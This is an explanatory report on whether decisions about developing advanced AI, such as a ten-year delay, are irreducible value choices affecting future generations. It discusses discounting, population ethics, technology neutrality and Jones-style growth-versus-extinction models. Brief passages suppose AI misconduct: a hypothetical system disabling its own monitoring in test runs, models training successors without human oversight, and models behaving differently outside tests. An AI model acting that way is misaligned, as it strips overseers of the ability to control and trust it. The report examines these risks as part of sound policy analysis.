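# Value Choices on Behalf of Future Generations in the Development of Advanced AI

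## What the question is and the ideas needed to discuss it

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. Development choices are decisions about whether, when, how fast and in what form to build or release it. They may shape the lives and values of people who do not yet exist and have no say in them. The debate is about whether these choices are value choices and whether economic and technical analysis can settle them.

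One such choice is whether a government should license an advanced AI system today or hold it back for ten years while researchers try to make it safer. If the system works as its builders hope, medicine will advance much faster, but if it goes badly wrong, it could kill everyone. Actual delays have been far shorter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The example uses ten years because that is long enough to make the gains and losses easy to see.

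Among people alive now, the old and the sick lose most from waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over a decade. Developing advanced AI a decade sooner would save fewer people than that, because no medicine would prevent every death and new treatments take time to reach hospitals, but the number could still be large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A healthy 20-year-old loses less from a ten-year delay, because she will very probably survive it and get the same medicine at 30 from a safer system.

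Some future people will be born whatever the government decides, such as a child conceived the month before the decision (barring a catastrophe before the birth). The delay probably benefits her, since few children die before the age of ten and she has a whole life to lose if the system fails. But few future people are like her, because large policies change who meets whom and when couples have children, and therefore who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. A decision about AI that altered jobs, incomes and where people live would presumably have the same effect on a larger scale.

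For most people who might come later, the choice between early release and delay affects whether they exist at all. If early release ends in extinction, none of them will. If it does not, early release and delay still lead to two different populations. Suppose the government waits, and a woman is born in 2060 who would not have been born otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether she gained from the delay, since she would not have existed to miss out if the government had gone ahead. They call this the non-identity problem.

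### Value-laden is not the same as irreducible

A development choice is value-laden if it embodies or requires a judgement about what is good, right or fair, and not only about facts. The ten-year delay looks like a clear case, because somebody has to weigh the deaths of old people this decade against a risk to everyone who comes after. A choice is irreducible if economic or technical analysis cannot fully decide it. People often assume without argument that a value-laden choice must also be irreducible, but this needs to be argued for.

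A highway agency that sets a speed limit makes a value judgement, because it trades deaths against travel time. It can still calculate that trade-off by putting a money figure on each death avoided, estimated from what people pay for safer cars or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. An economist can say that delaying AI is the same kind of problem with larger numbers, and pointing out that AI development involves values does not answer that argument.

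A choice is irreducible only if something would remain undecided even with all the facts in, so ignorance of the facts does not make a choice irreducible either. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He claims no precision for the number, and he expects the basic disputes behind it to stay open until it is too late to change course. If he is right, any calculation about the delay rests on guesses. That is a serious practical problem, but better evidence would fix it.

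People who make the claim differ on what that something is. "Irreducible" has at least three readings, though this three-way division is the report's own and not an established classification.

The mildest reading is that the analysis needs ethical inputs. Two analysts can agree on every fact about the delay and still reach opposite answers, because one gives a year of life in 2126 full weight and the other gives it one-twentieth of that weight. For example, when Bostrom adds a 3% yearly discount on future years of life to his basic model, the best launch date moves later. When he also assumes that life after a successful launch would be far better than life now, the same kind of discounting can move the date earlier. On this reading, the calculation still gives an answer once someone supplies the inputs.

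A stronger reading is that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. In a hypothetical case, early release would save 300 million lives but leave AI systems running the courts and ministries that people used to run. On this reading, there is no correct answer to how many lives self-government is worth, so any number an analyst used would be arbitrary, not just controversial.

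The last reading is that the choice changes the standards by which people judge it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) includes the values that steer humanity's future among five areas in which AI could have effects lasting many generations. Suppose that people who grow up with AI companions come to regard human friendship as one taste among others. They would think the release went well, while most people in 2026 would think something important was lost. An analyst who wants to satisfy people's preferences has to choose between the two groups' preferences, and the first group's exist only because of the release.

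It matters which reading is at issue, because a reply to one may not address the others. An economist can deal with disputed ethical inputs by running the model under many of them. If the answer never changes, the dispute makes no practical difference. But repeated runs do not help if two quantities in the model have no common unit.

### Expected value, discounting and whom to count

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. To see it at work, put some invented numbers on the delay. Say that release today carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, that ten years of safety work would cut this to 5%, and that a successful system would end all other deaths at once. Ignore births. Then:

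- Release now costs 10% of 8 billion, or 800 million expected deaths.
- Waiting costs 620 million deaths during the decade, plus 5% of the remaining 7.4 billion or so, for a total of about 990 million.

Release leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting. But if the system would prevent only half of the decade's deaths, expected deaths under release rise to about 1.08 billion, and waiting becomes the better option. The result changes because of a different guess about medicine, even though both calculations use the same values.

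Developers' choices also affect the probabilities, so the 10% in the example is partly a result of earlier choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with set odds, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their systems. He concludes that how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it. He rejects a pause but wants slower progress.

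Discounting means scaling down future costs and benefits. At a yearly rate $r$, a benefit $t$ years away counts for $1/(1+r)^t$ as much as the same benefit today. A benefit a century away therefore counts for about 5% as much at a 3% rate and about 37% as much at a 1% rate. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal when weighing effects on future generations.

Pure time preference is easily confused with the social discount rate. Pure time preference is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. The social discount rate, which governments use in public decisions, applies to costs and benefits measured in consumption. It can be positive even for someone with no pure time preference, because an extra dollar does less for rich people, and later generations may well be richer. Economists connect the two rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule.

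Views also differ on whose wellbeing counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. In the debate about when to build AI, this usually means people now alive, as it does in Bostrom's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider version that counts everyone who will actually exist at some time, but not people who never will. This version includes a child born in 2030, whom Bostrom's excludes. An impersonal view counts the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live, whoever they turn out to be.

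These views can favor very different futures. In one possible future, the 8 billion people alive now live 41 more years each on average, and then humanity dies out. In another, they live 40 more years each on average, and 100 billion people with good lives follow them. Someone who counts only people now alive, and only the length of their lives, has to prefer the future that ends in extinction. A person-affecting view can also count how living people feel about being the last, and most would presumably hate the idea. On an impersonal view, the extra year is tiny next to 100 billion lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think that a plausible ethics of future generations must be impersonal or must combine impersonal and person-affecting considerations.

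An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Clarke and Whittlestone class a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people as a global catastrophe. If it killed 400 million, or one person in twenty, the 7.6 billion survivors could rebuild. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove might kill far fewer people and still be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would be permanent. The literature calls this lock-in. In the ten-year delay example, the loss from extinction on the person-affecting view is 8 billion early deaths, while on the impersonal view it also includes all the lives that would have followed.

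### Where AI stood in late 2026

These questions have become pressing because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said on 3 December 2026 that Claude led about 3% of the process of building a new model in March and 26% in August. He added that, without intervention, models might train the next generation with no human oversight "as early as next year", as Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reported. The best outside check on these claims by a developer about itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times,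 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* noted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's result but grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, rather than a lasting acceleration. Nobody knows whether the speed-up will continue. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in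 that conclusion.

### Five views

People who disagree about development choices mostly start from one of five views. Some hold that technology itself is neutral and only its uses can be good or bad. Others would weigh the choice economically, comparing the gains from faster growth and better health with the risk of extinction. A third group puts people now alive first and judges the timing of AI by its effects on them. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what we ought to do now, so future generations dominate the choice. A fifth group holds that the present generation should avoid steps that later generations could not undo, or could undo only with more hardship than they could reasonably bear.

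## Whether technology is neutral or carries values

The value-neutrality thesis is the view that technology itself is neutral. The same knife, for example, can peel an orange or kill someone. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but according to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, it remains common among the public and people who develop technology. If it is true, a company may seem to make no value choice by building advanced AI, because values would come in only later, with the users.

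### Pitt's case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the most developed argument for the thesis, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Miller reconstructs it like this:

1. An artefact contains values in a meaningful sense only if people can identify those values in it empirically.
2. People cannot identify values in artefacts empirically.
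3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues that nobody can identify values in artefacts. His example is a highway overpass whose builder supposedly kept it low to stop buses from passing under it. He asks his opponent to point to the value in the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height of the overpass as a number, alongside others such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one a human value and the other a measurement. In the finished bridge, he sees only bricks, stones and pavement.

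Even if an artefact did contain a value, it would be hard to say whose. The football stadium at Pitt's university means prestige to the president and a possible career to the players, and these values belong to the people who look at it. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, strong enough to motivate action, and a stadium cannot endorse anything. Miller objects that this definition comes close to assuming that artefacts cannot contain values. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open where values can be found.

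Pitt accepts that people's values shape technology, because he thinks they shape every human decision and a machine is the product of many decisions. On this view, calling a machine value-laden means only that people made it, which is the trivial sense referred to in the argument's conclusion. His example is the F-16 fighter jet, which can delight the crowd by flying over a football game or can kill, depending on what people decide to do with it.

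Pitt also suspects that critics of neutrality want to blame machines for what people do. He argues that if a car's brakes fail and the car hits a child, either the owner neglected the brakes or somebody built or inspected them badly. Miller answers that the neutrality thesis is equally useful for avoiding blame, since arms dealers use it to say that they merely supply tools.

### Dikes, bridges and fishing boats

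In the next chapter of the same collection, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes defend the opposite view. One can describe what a knife does without mentioning the good or bad ends that cutting serves. But in the passage that Miller quotes, they argue that a sea dike's function, keeping out floods, can hardly be told apart from the value of safety. For an object to carry a value, they also require that the value depend on the object's physical properties. A stamp's value does not count if it comes from rarity, because rarity is not a physical property of the stamp.

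This account depends heavily on the designers' intentions. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects that it makes an artefact's values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. He would instead look at which actions the artefact makes more likely in the circumstances.

The most famous example in this debate is the one behind Pitt's blueprint. Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. He claims that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, kept them low so that twelve-foot buses could not use his parkways. This would make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transit, to reach the public park at Jones Beach. If the story is true, the bridges had a discriminatory effect even when no one who drove under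 them was prejudiced, so it is hard to attribute the wrong to how people used them.

The evidence for this story is shaky, though. Winner relies on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, including a planner's remark that Moses had made sure buses would never use the parkways. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999, as Heyndels (2023) recounts in *Technology and Neutrality*. Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, found no simple answer to whether Moses gave the order. Heyndels points out that the philosophical argument can survive without the history. Defenders of neutrality claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a merely possible bridge of this kind is enough to refute them. That seems right as a point about what is possible, but an imaginary bridge is no evidence of how often real technology works this way.

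Winner's example of the tomato harvester is better evidence on that point. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. As far as Winner knows, nobody thinks the inventors planned this. He says the harvester embodies a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. A skeptic could accept these figures and still say that the machine only had unequal effects.

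An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) sets out the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technology can do harm even when nobody involved has bad motives. Morrow calls technology neutral if it has bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or do not know what they are doing. He argues that technology makes some actions easier, which changes what ordinary people choose. A fisherman with a rod can hardly overfish, but industrial equipment makes it easy. Each crew gains by catching more, even though all of them lose if the fish run out. The stock can collapse without any crew being vicious or ignorant, so the equipment is not neutral by Morrow's definition.

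The essay does not fully accept this argument, because a fisherman who knows about the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. It adds that technology can also help prevent overfishing, since cheap monitoring makes catch limits easier to enforce.

Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, starts from a similar view of technology but defends neutrality. He describes a technology as adding or removing a route from one state of the world to another, as a tunnel does for travelers. He argues that the route has no value in itself and that people reveal their own values by taking it. Iba and Morrow mostly agree about what technology does but disagree about whether to call it neutral. Pitt could accept the fishing example too, because he denies only that the boat *contains* a value.

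Morrow's point is more useful to someone deciding whether to build a technology, because it means that a technology can have bad results even when its users mean well. Suppose an AI tool lets each job applicant send 300 polished applications instead of 20. Every applicant has a good reason to use it, but employers receive more applications than they can read. The developer could have foreseen this and cannot blame it on misuse.

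### Miller's condition and Heyndels's doubts

Miller gives a sufficient condition for an artefact to carry a value: it performs a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to do so effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His examples include city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. If the bars have no other justification, the bench embodies hostility to the homeless.

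A city could reply that the bars help old people stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the bench no longer meets the condition, but it could still carry values, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. Miller also discusses an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera does not meet the condition either, but he thinks it may reveal its makers' assumptions about who their users are.

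Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last. A legislature can repeal a discriminatory law in a day, but it cannot raise 200 bridges that quickly. The New York subway has many staircases and few elevators, and making it accessible to disabled people would mean digging up much of it again. The original builders could have included access at a reasonable cost. Who can take the train still depends on their priorities, long after the public's priorities have changed. This part of the neutrality debate bears most directly on future generations.

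Software can last too. In 2015 a single computer from the 1980s still ran the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and replacing it would have cost at least $1.5 million. Durability alone doesn't give a technology a moral value, but it makes any value the technology does carry matter more.

Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can carry values but thinks Miller argues for it badly. To show that a value can exist even when someone cannot identify it, Miller describes a blind woman who admires excellence in archery but cannot recognize a good archer. Heyndels replies that she might recognize one by other means, such as how the archer talks about the sport. Heyndels also argues that one person's failure to identify a value does not make it unidentifiable. For example, someone who cannot program could never tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's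 posts, but a programmer could.

Miller also argues that a danger sign embodies safety because it needs the right shape and reflectiveness to work. Heyndels thinks a defender of neutrality can grant this and still insist that the metal is neutral, whatever it helps to express.

Heyndels argues that Pitt misunderstands what an artefact is. A complete physical description of a hammer would leave out that it is for driving nails, and without knowing that, nobody could call it a bad hammer. Artefacts have functions, and researchers routinely identify functions empirically. Historians find out what a builder intended, and anthropologists find out that a totem pole holds a tribe together even if no member of the tribe meant it to. If an artefact's function is morally good or bad, identifying that function is a way to identify the artefact's value.

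This is the best reply to the blueprint challenge, but it is not conclusive. A historian can use archives to establish that a city put spikes on its benches to keep homeless people away, but not that doing so was wrong, which is a moral judgement. Pitt could accept that the bench has this function and still say that the value is in us. Heyndels also allows an artefact's values to change when most of its later uses differ from the original purpose. This answers Klenk's objection but gives use a larger role than opponents of neutrality usually want.

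### From artefacts to the decision to build advanced AI

People who call AI development a value choice do not need to show that technology can carry values, and showing this would not be enough to prove their claim. If Pitt is right that technology is neutral but every human decision is value-laden, then the decision to develop advanced AI is value-laden too. Heyndels's view, if correct, establishes that some artefacts can carry values, but it does not follow that advanced AI will.

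However, if every decision is value-laden, even a decision to repaint an office, then the conclusion is trivial. A more interesting claim would be that people with different reasonable values would make different development choices even if they agreed on the facts.

Miller draws the stronger conclusion that if an artefact embodies an evil value, people should not weigh its benefits against its harms at all, just as they do not excuse slavery because it lowered prices. An AI system built to pick out dissidents for arrest might well embody such a value. This is much harder to say of advanced AI in general, which could be used to develop new medicines as well as new weapons.

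The choice of a research goal is a better test of whether technology is neutral. Many companies and researchers aim for "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often present AGI as a purely technical target when it depends on political, social and ethical judgements. The paper compares intelligence to health, since both words imply that some abilities are desirable. OpenAI has defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still be useless to someone caring for a sick parent without pay. According to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a definition under which AGI is achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

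The word "general" is no clearer than "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers have meant by it, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it was not trained on. A laboratory might be able to afford to train either a model that does every office job passably or one that designs drugs brilliantly and does nothing else. Engineers can measure how well each model works, but those measurements don't determine which one the laboratory ought to want.

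Other researchers think a better definition would fix the problem. Morris and colleagues, for example, propose levels of AGI, modeled on the levels of driving automation, that could be openly tied to particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, but they doubt any definition could free the term from its hype, and they prefer many specific goals to one grand one. They make a good case that choosing the goal is a value choice. Whether it is a bad choice is a separate question, and a company could stop using the term "AGI" without changing the model it trains.

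Training gives a more direct example. Companies typically train a language model to predict text and then to give the kind of answers they want, often by having people rate its answers or by writing principles for it to follow. Suppose a user says she is going to stop taking her antidepressants and asks how. The company can train the model to explain how, out of respect for her decision, or to press her to see a doctor first. Training it to refuse is not neutral either, because that puts caution ahead of helping her.

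Pitt's challenge has some force here. The model consists of billions of numbers, none of them labeled "respect for patients", and even expert programmers cannot read its values from those numbers the way they might read Twitter's code. But they can change details of the question and see how the answers change, and they can read the company's instructions to its raters. Miller treats design documents as evidence of this kind, and mentions a computer game for teaching girls to program whose documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. The evidence about a model's values is fallible, because the model may behave differently outside the tests.

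A model trained to refuse help with biological weapons probably comes close to meeting Miller's condition, since the company has no other reason to train it that way. The chips that run the model do not meet it, because they have many other uses.

Advanced AI might also be a counterexample to the neutrality thesis in a way that dikes and bridges are not. Iba concedes that he would have to revisit his argument if AI systems began making their own value judgements. The IEET essay makes a similar concession about technology that develops its own preferences and acts on them. Pitt asks whose values an artefact contains, and the answer could then be the artefact's own.

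The choices discussed so far concern what kind of AI to build. Winner separates such design choices from the "yes or no" choice of whether to adopt a technology at all. A legislature could settle every detail of a model's training and still have to decide whether to license it now or hold it back for ten years. Winner rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit, but he thinks people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the early choices hard to change, and he compares those choices to laws that bind many generations.

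### How much evidence of safety is enough

Another argument that development choices are value-laden, known as the argument from inductive risk, does not depend on whether artefacts contain values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists can make a mistake by accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Miller illustrates this with a cheaper method of casting concrete ceilings. Someone who cares most about safety will demand more proof that the method is safe than someone who cares most about cost. Pitt himself uses Rudner's paper to support his claim that all human decisions are value-laden.

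The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing an AI system that turns out to be safe and $L$ the loss from releasing one that does not, both compared with not releasing it. If the probability of failure is $p$, the expected value of release is

$$(1-p)B - pL$$

This is positive only if $p < B/(B+L)$. If the loss would be 9 times the benefit, release is justified only when the probability of failure is below 10%. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the testers estimate $p$ at 3%. Two officials who both believe them can still disagree about release if one thinks $L = 9B$ and the other thinks $L = 99B$.

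The threshold also affects how much testing is enough. If testers could run independent trials, each just like the real release, they would need about 30 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. They would need about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. The 95% confidence level is also a choice, and someone who fears failure more might insist on 99%. Nobody can run such trials for a risk of extinction, because a single failure would be the catastrophe, so the estimate of $p$ has to rest on indirect evidence.

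The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act set the threshold. On this view, the testers should report only the 3% estimate. This division of labor is attractive because AI testers have no special authority on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the same estimate can be useful to people with different amounts at stake.

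Rudner had already considered this kind of reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 3% accepts a claim about the probability, and the evidence for that claim may also be too weak. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument decades later, finds the same problem earlier in the research, such as when scientists classify unclear results.

Suppose that an AI system tries to switch off its own monitoring in 4 of 200 test runs and does something ambiguous in another 6. If the testers use the share of bad runs as their estimate of $p$, they get 2% if they count only the clear cases and 5% if they also count the ambiguous ones. When $L = 24B$, the threshold is 4%, so whether the system is released depends on how they classify those six runs. They could publish both figures, which would preserve much of Jeffrey's proposal. But months of testing involve hundreds of small judgements like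 this, and they cannot publish a separate figure for each combination.

Even if Jeffrey is right, the release is still a value choice, because somebody has to set the threshold. His view only moves that job from the testers to a regulator or a company's board. On Rudner's argument, however, the choice is irreducible only in the weakest sense, because the formula's only outside inputs are $B$ and $L$, and an economist may offer to estimate both.

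## The economic view: weighing growth against the risk of extinction

Some economists try to estimate the benefit and the loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models long-run growth, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking in return for much faster economic growth. Several later papers build on this one. The figures below are from the working paper. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), was published in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

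### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines that society can run an advanced AI for $T$ years and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and each year there is a probability $\delta$ that the AI kills everyone. After $T$ years, consumption has risen from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the probability that humanity has survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

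Let $u(c)$ be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption $c$, with death counted as zero. For $N$ people and a rate of pure time preference $\rho$, expected welfare is

$$e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\cdot u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Suppose society runs the AI for slightly longer. Per extra year, each person faces an expected loss of $\delta u(c)$, which is the probability of death times what a year of life is worth. Each person also gains $g\,c\,u'(c)$, because consumption rises by $gc$ and every additional dollar adds $u'(c)$ to utility. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

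$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

$N$ and $\rho$ do not appear in the rule because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. Two people who disagree about pure time preference would therefore switch the AI off at the same moment.

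To find $v$ today, Jones uses the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay \$1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about this size. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, \$10 million comes to \$250,000 a year. That is roughly six times the \$40,000 the average American consumes in a year, so $v$ is about 6.

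Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, a figure Jones admits he made up. Then $g/\delta=10$, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. When $\gamma=1$, known as log utility, doubling a person's consumption adds the same utility whether she is poor or rich. If today's consumption is 1, then $v(c)=6+\ln c$, so $\ln c$ has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The probability of extinction over those 40 years is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or about one in three.

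When $\gamma=2$, utility is $7-1/c$ and $v(c)=7c-1$. This reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, after only 4.5 years.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Growth in consumption | Years the AI runs | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three values of $\gamma$. With log utility, doubling the invented risk figure from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never using the AI.

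### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Utility has an upper limit when $\gamma$ is above 1. With $\gamma=2$, it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year of life by only a sixth. In slides on the same work, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and that rich people need more years to enjoy what they have.

The second half of the 2023 paper treats the choice as a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once, with probability $\delta$, or makes people permanently richer. In the extreme case, which Jones calls a singularity, consumption immediately becomes infinite. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the highest acceptable risk with $\gamma=2$ would be one in seven, or 14%, because a six-in-seven chance of the maximum utility of 7 is worth the same as today's utility of 6. But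 Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which would bring people closer to that maximum anyway. This halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If successful AI brings 10% growth instead of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, so infinite wealth justifies only 2.2 percentage points more risk than very fast growth.

Because log utility has no upper limit, it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and thinks it supports the usual practice of assuming that $\gamma$ is above 1.

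Some evidence supports that assumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a value above 1 because most estimates for individuals are that high, but they warn that the way an individual spreads consumption over time may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, gives a reason to doubt the fixed limit, taken from the economist Philip Trammell. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If new products keep raising the limit, Jones's cautious results underestimate what AI could offer.

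### What changes if AI lengthens lives

An AI that speeds up all research would probably speed up medicine too, so Jones also considers a case in which a successful AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
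| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, longer lives make far more difference than infinite wealth. Utility levels off as consumption grows, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting. Saving people from cancer therefore directly offsets the risk that AI kills them.

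A short calculation shows where the 25–30% comes from. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths remove another 1% each year. A permanent stream of life-years is then worth $1/0.02=50$ years today. Halving the death rate raises this to $1/0.015$, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50, so a 25% risk of extinction would be acceptable even if people gained nothing from being richer.

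In this version of the model, the effect of discounting depends on whether AI improves health. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for a singularity with $\gamma=2$ falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives that all later generations would have only with AI now count for much more.

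The model's last assumption, that the death rate without AI stays at 1% forever, deserves more suspicion than it gets. If ordinary medicine would halve that rate by 2150, AI would only make the improvement happen sooner, while extinction would still destroy everything that came after. A 91% risk of extinction would then be very hard to justify.

Jones acknowledges that his model also omits any additional harm from extinction itself. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to treat the two differently, which is that births can replace people who die one by one but cannot make up for extinction. When births balance ordinary deaths, only the extinction risk reduces the expected size of the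 future population.

### Waiting for safer AI

Jones also treats the gamble as a now-or-never choice, though he acknowledges that waiting may be best if it makes AI safer. Acemoglu and Lensman have shown that delay can be optimal when a technology's harms are irreversible.

Houlden fills two obvious gaps in the simple model, first by adding 2% growth in years when the AI is off. Switching it off then gives up less growth, and in the case that changes most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

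The second addition is a six-month pause. Houlden assumes that AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% annual risk, and that the pause would cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future, by at most 3.27%, only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes the larger cut in risk. In the other cases, it does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth.

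Houlden also let the length of the pause vary. In one result, the best pause was 5 years, which reduced the annual risk to 0.6%. In another, it was 13 years, which reduced the risk to 0.27%. In many other cases, not pausing seemed best. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had selected the best choice among similar ones instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some further cases, so the original post's conclusion that a pause is rarely worthwhile is unreliable.

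Even the corrected version assumes that risk falls simply because time passes. Houlden points out that a pause would need to be accompanied by investment in safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models that investment with an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. The company must keep the risk of losing control of AI below about 1% a month. It must also reach each level of capability no more than a year late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it.

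In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. If the company spent all its computing power on safety research, it could halve the danger about every three months, so it would need at least 17 of its 30 months to meet the limit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could satisfy both requirements.

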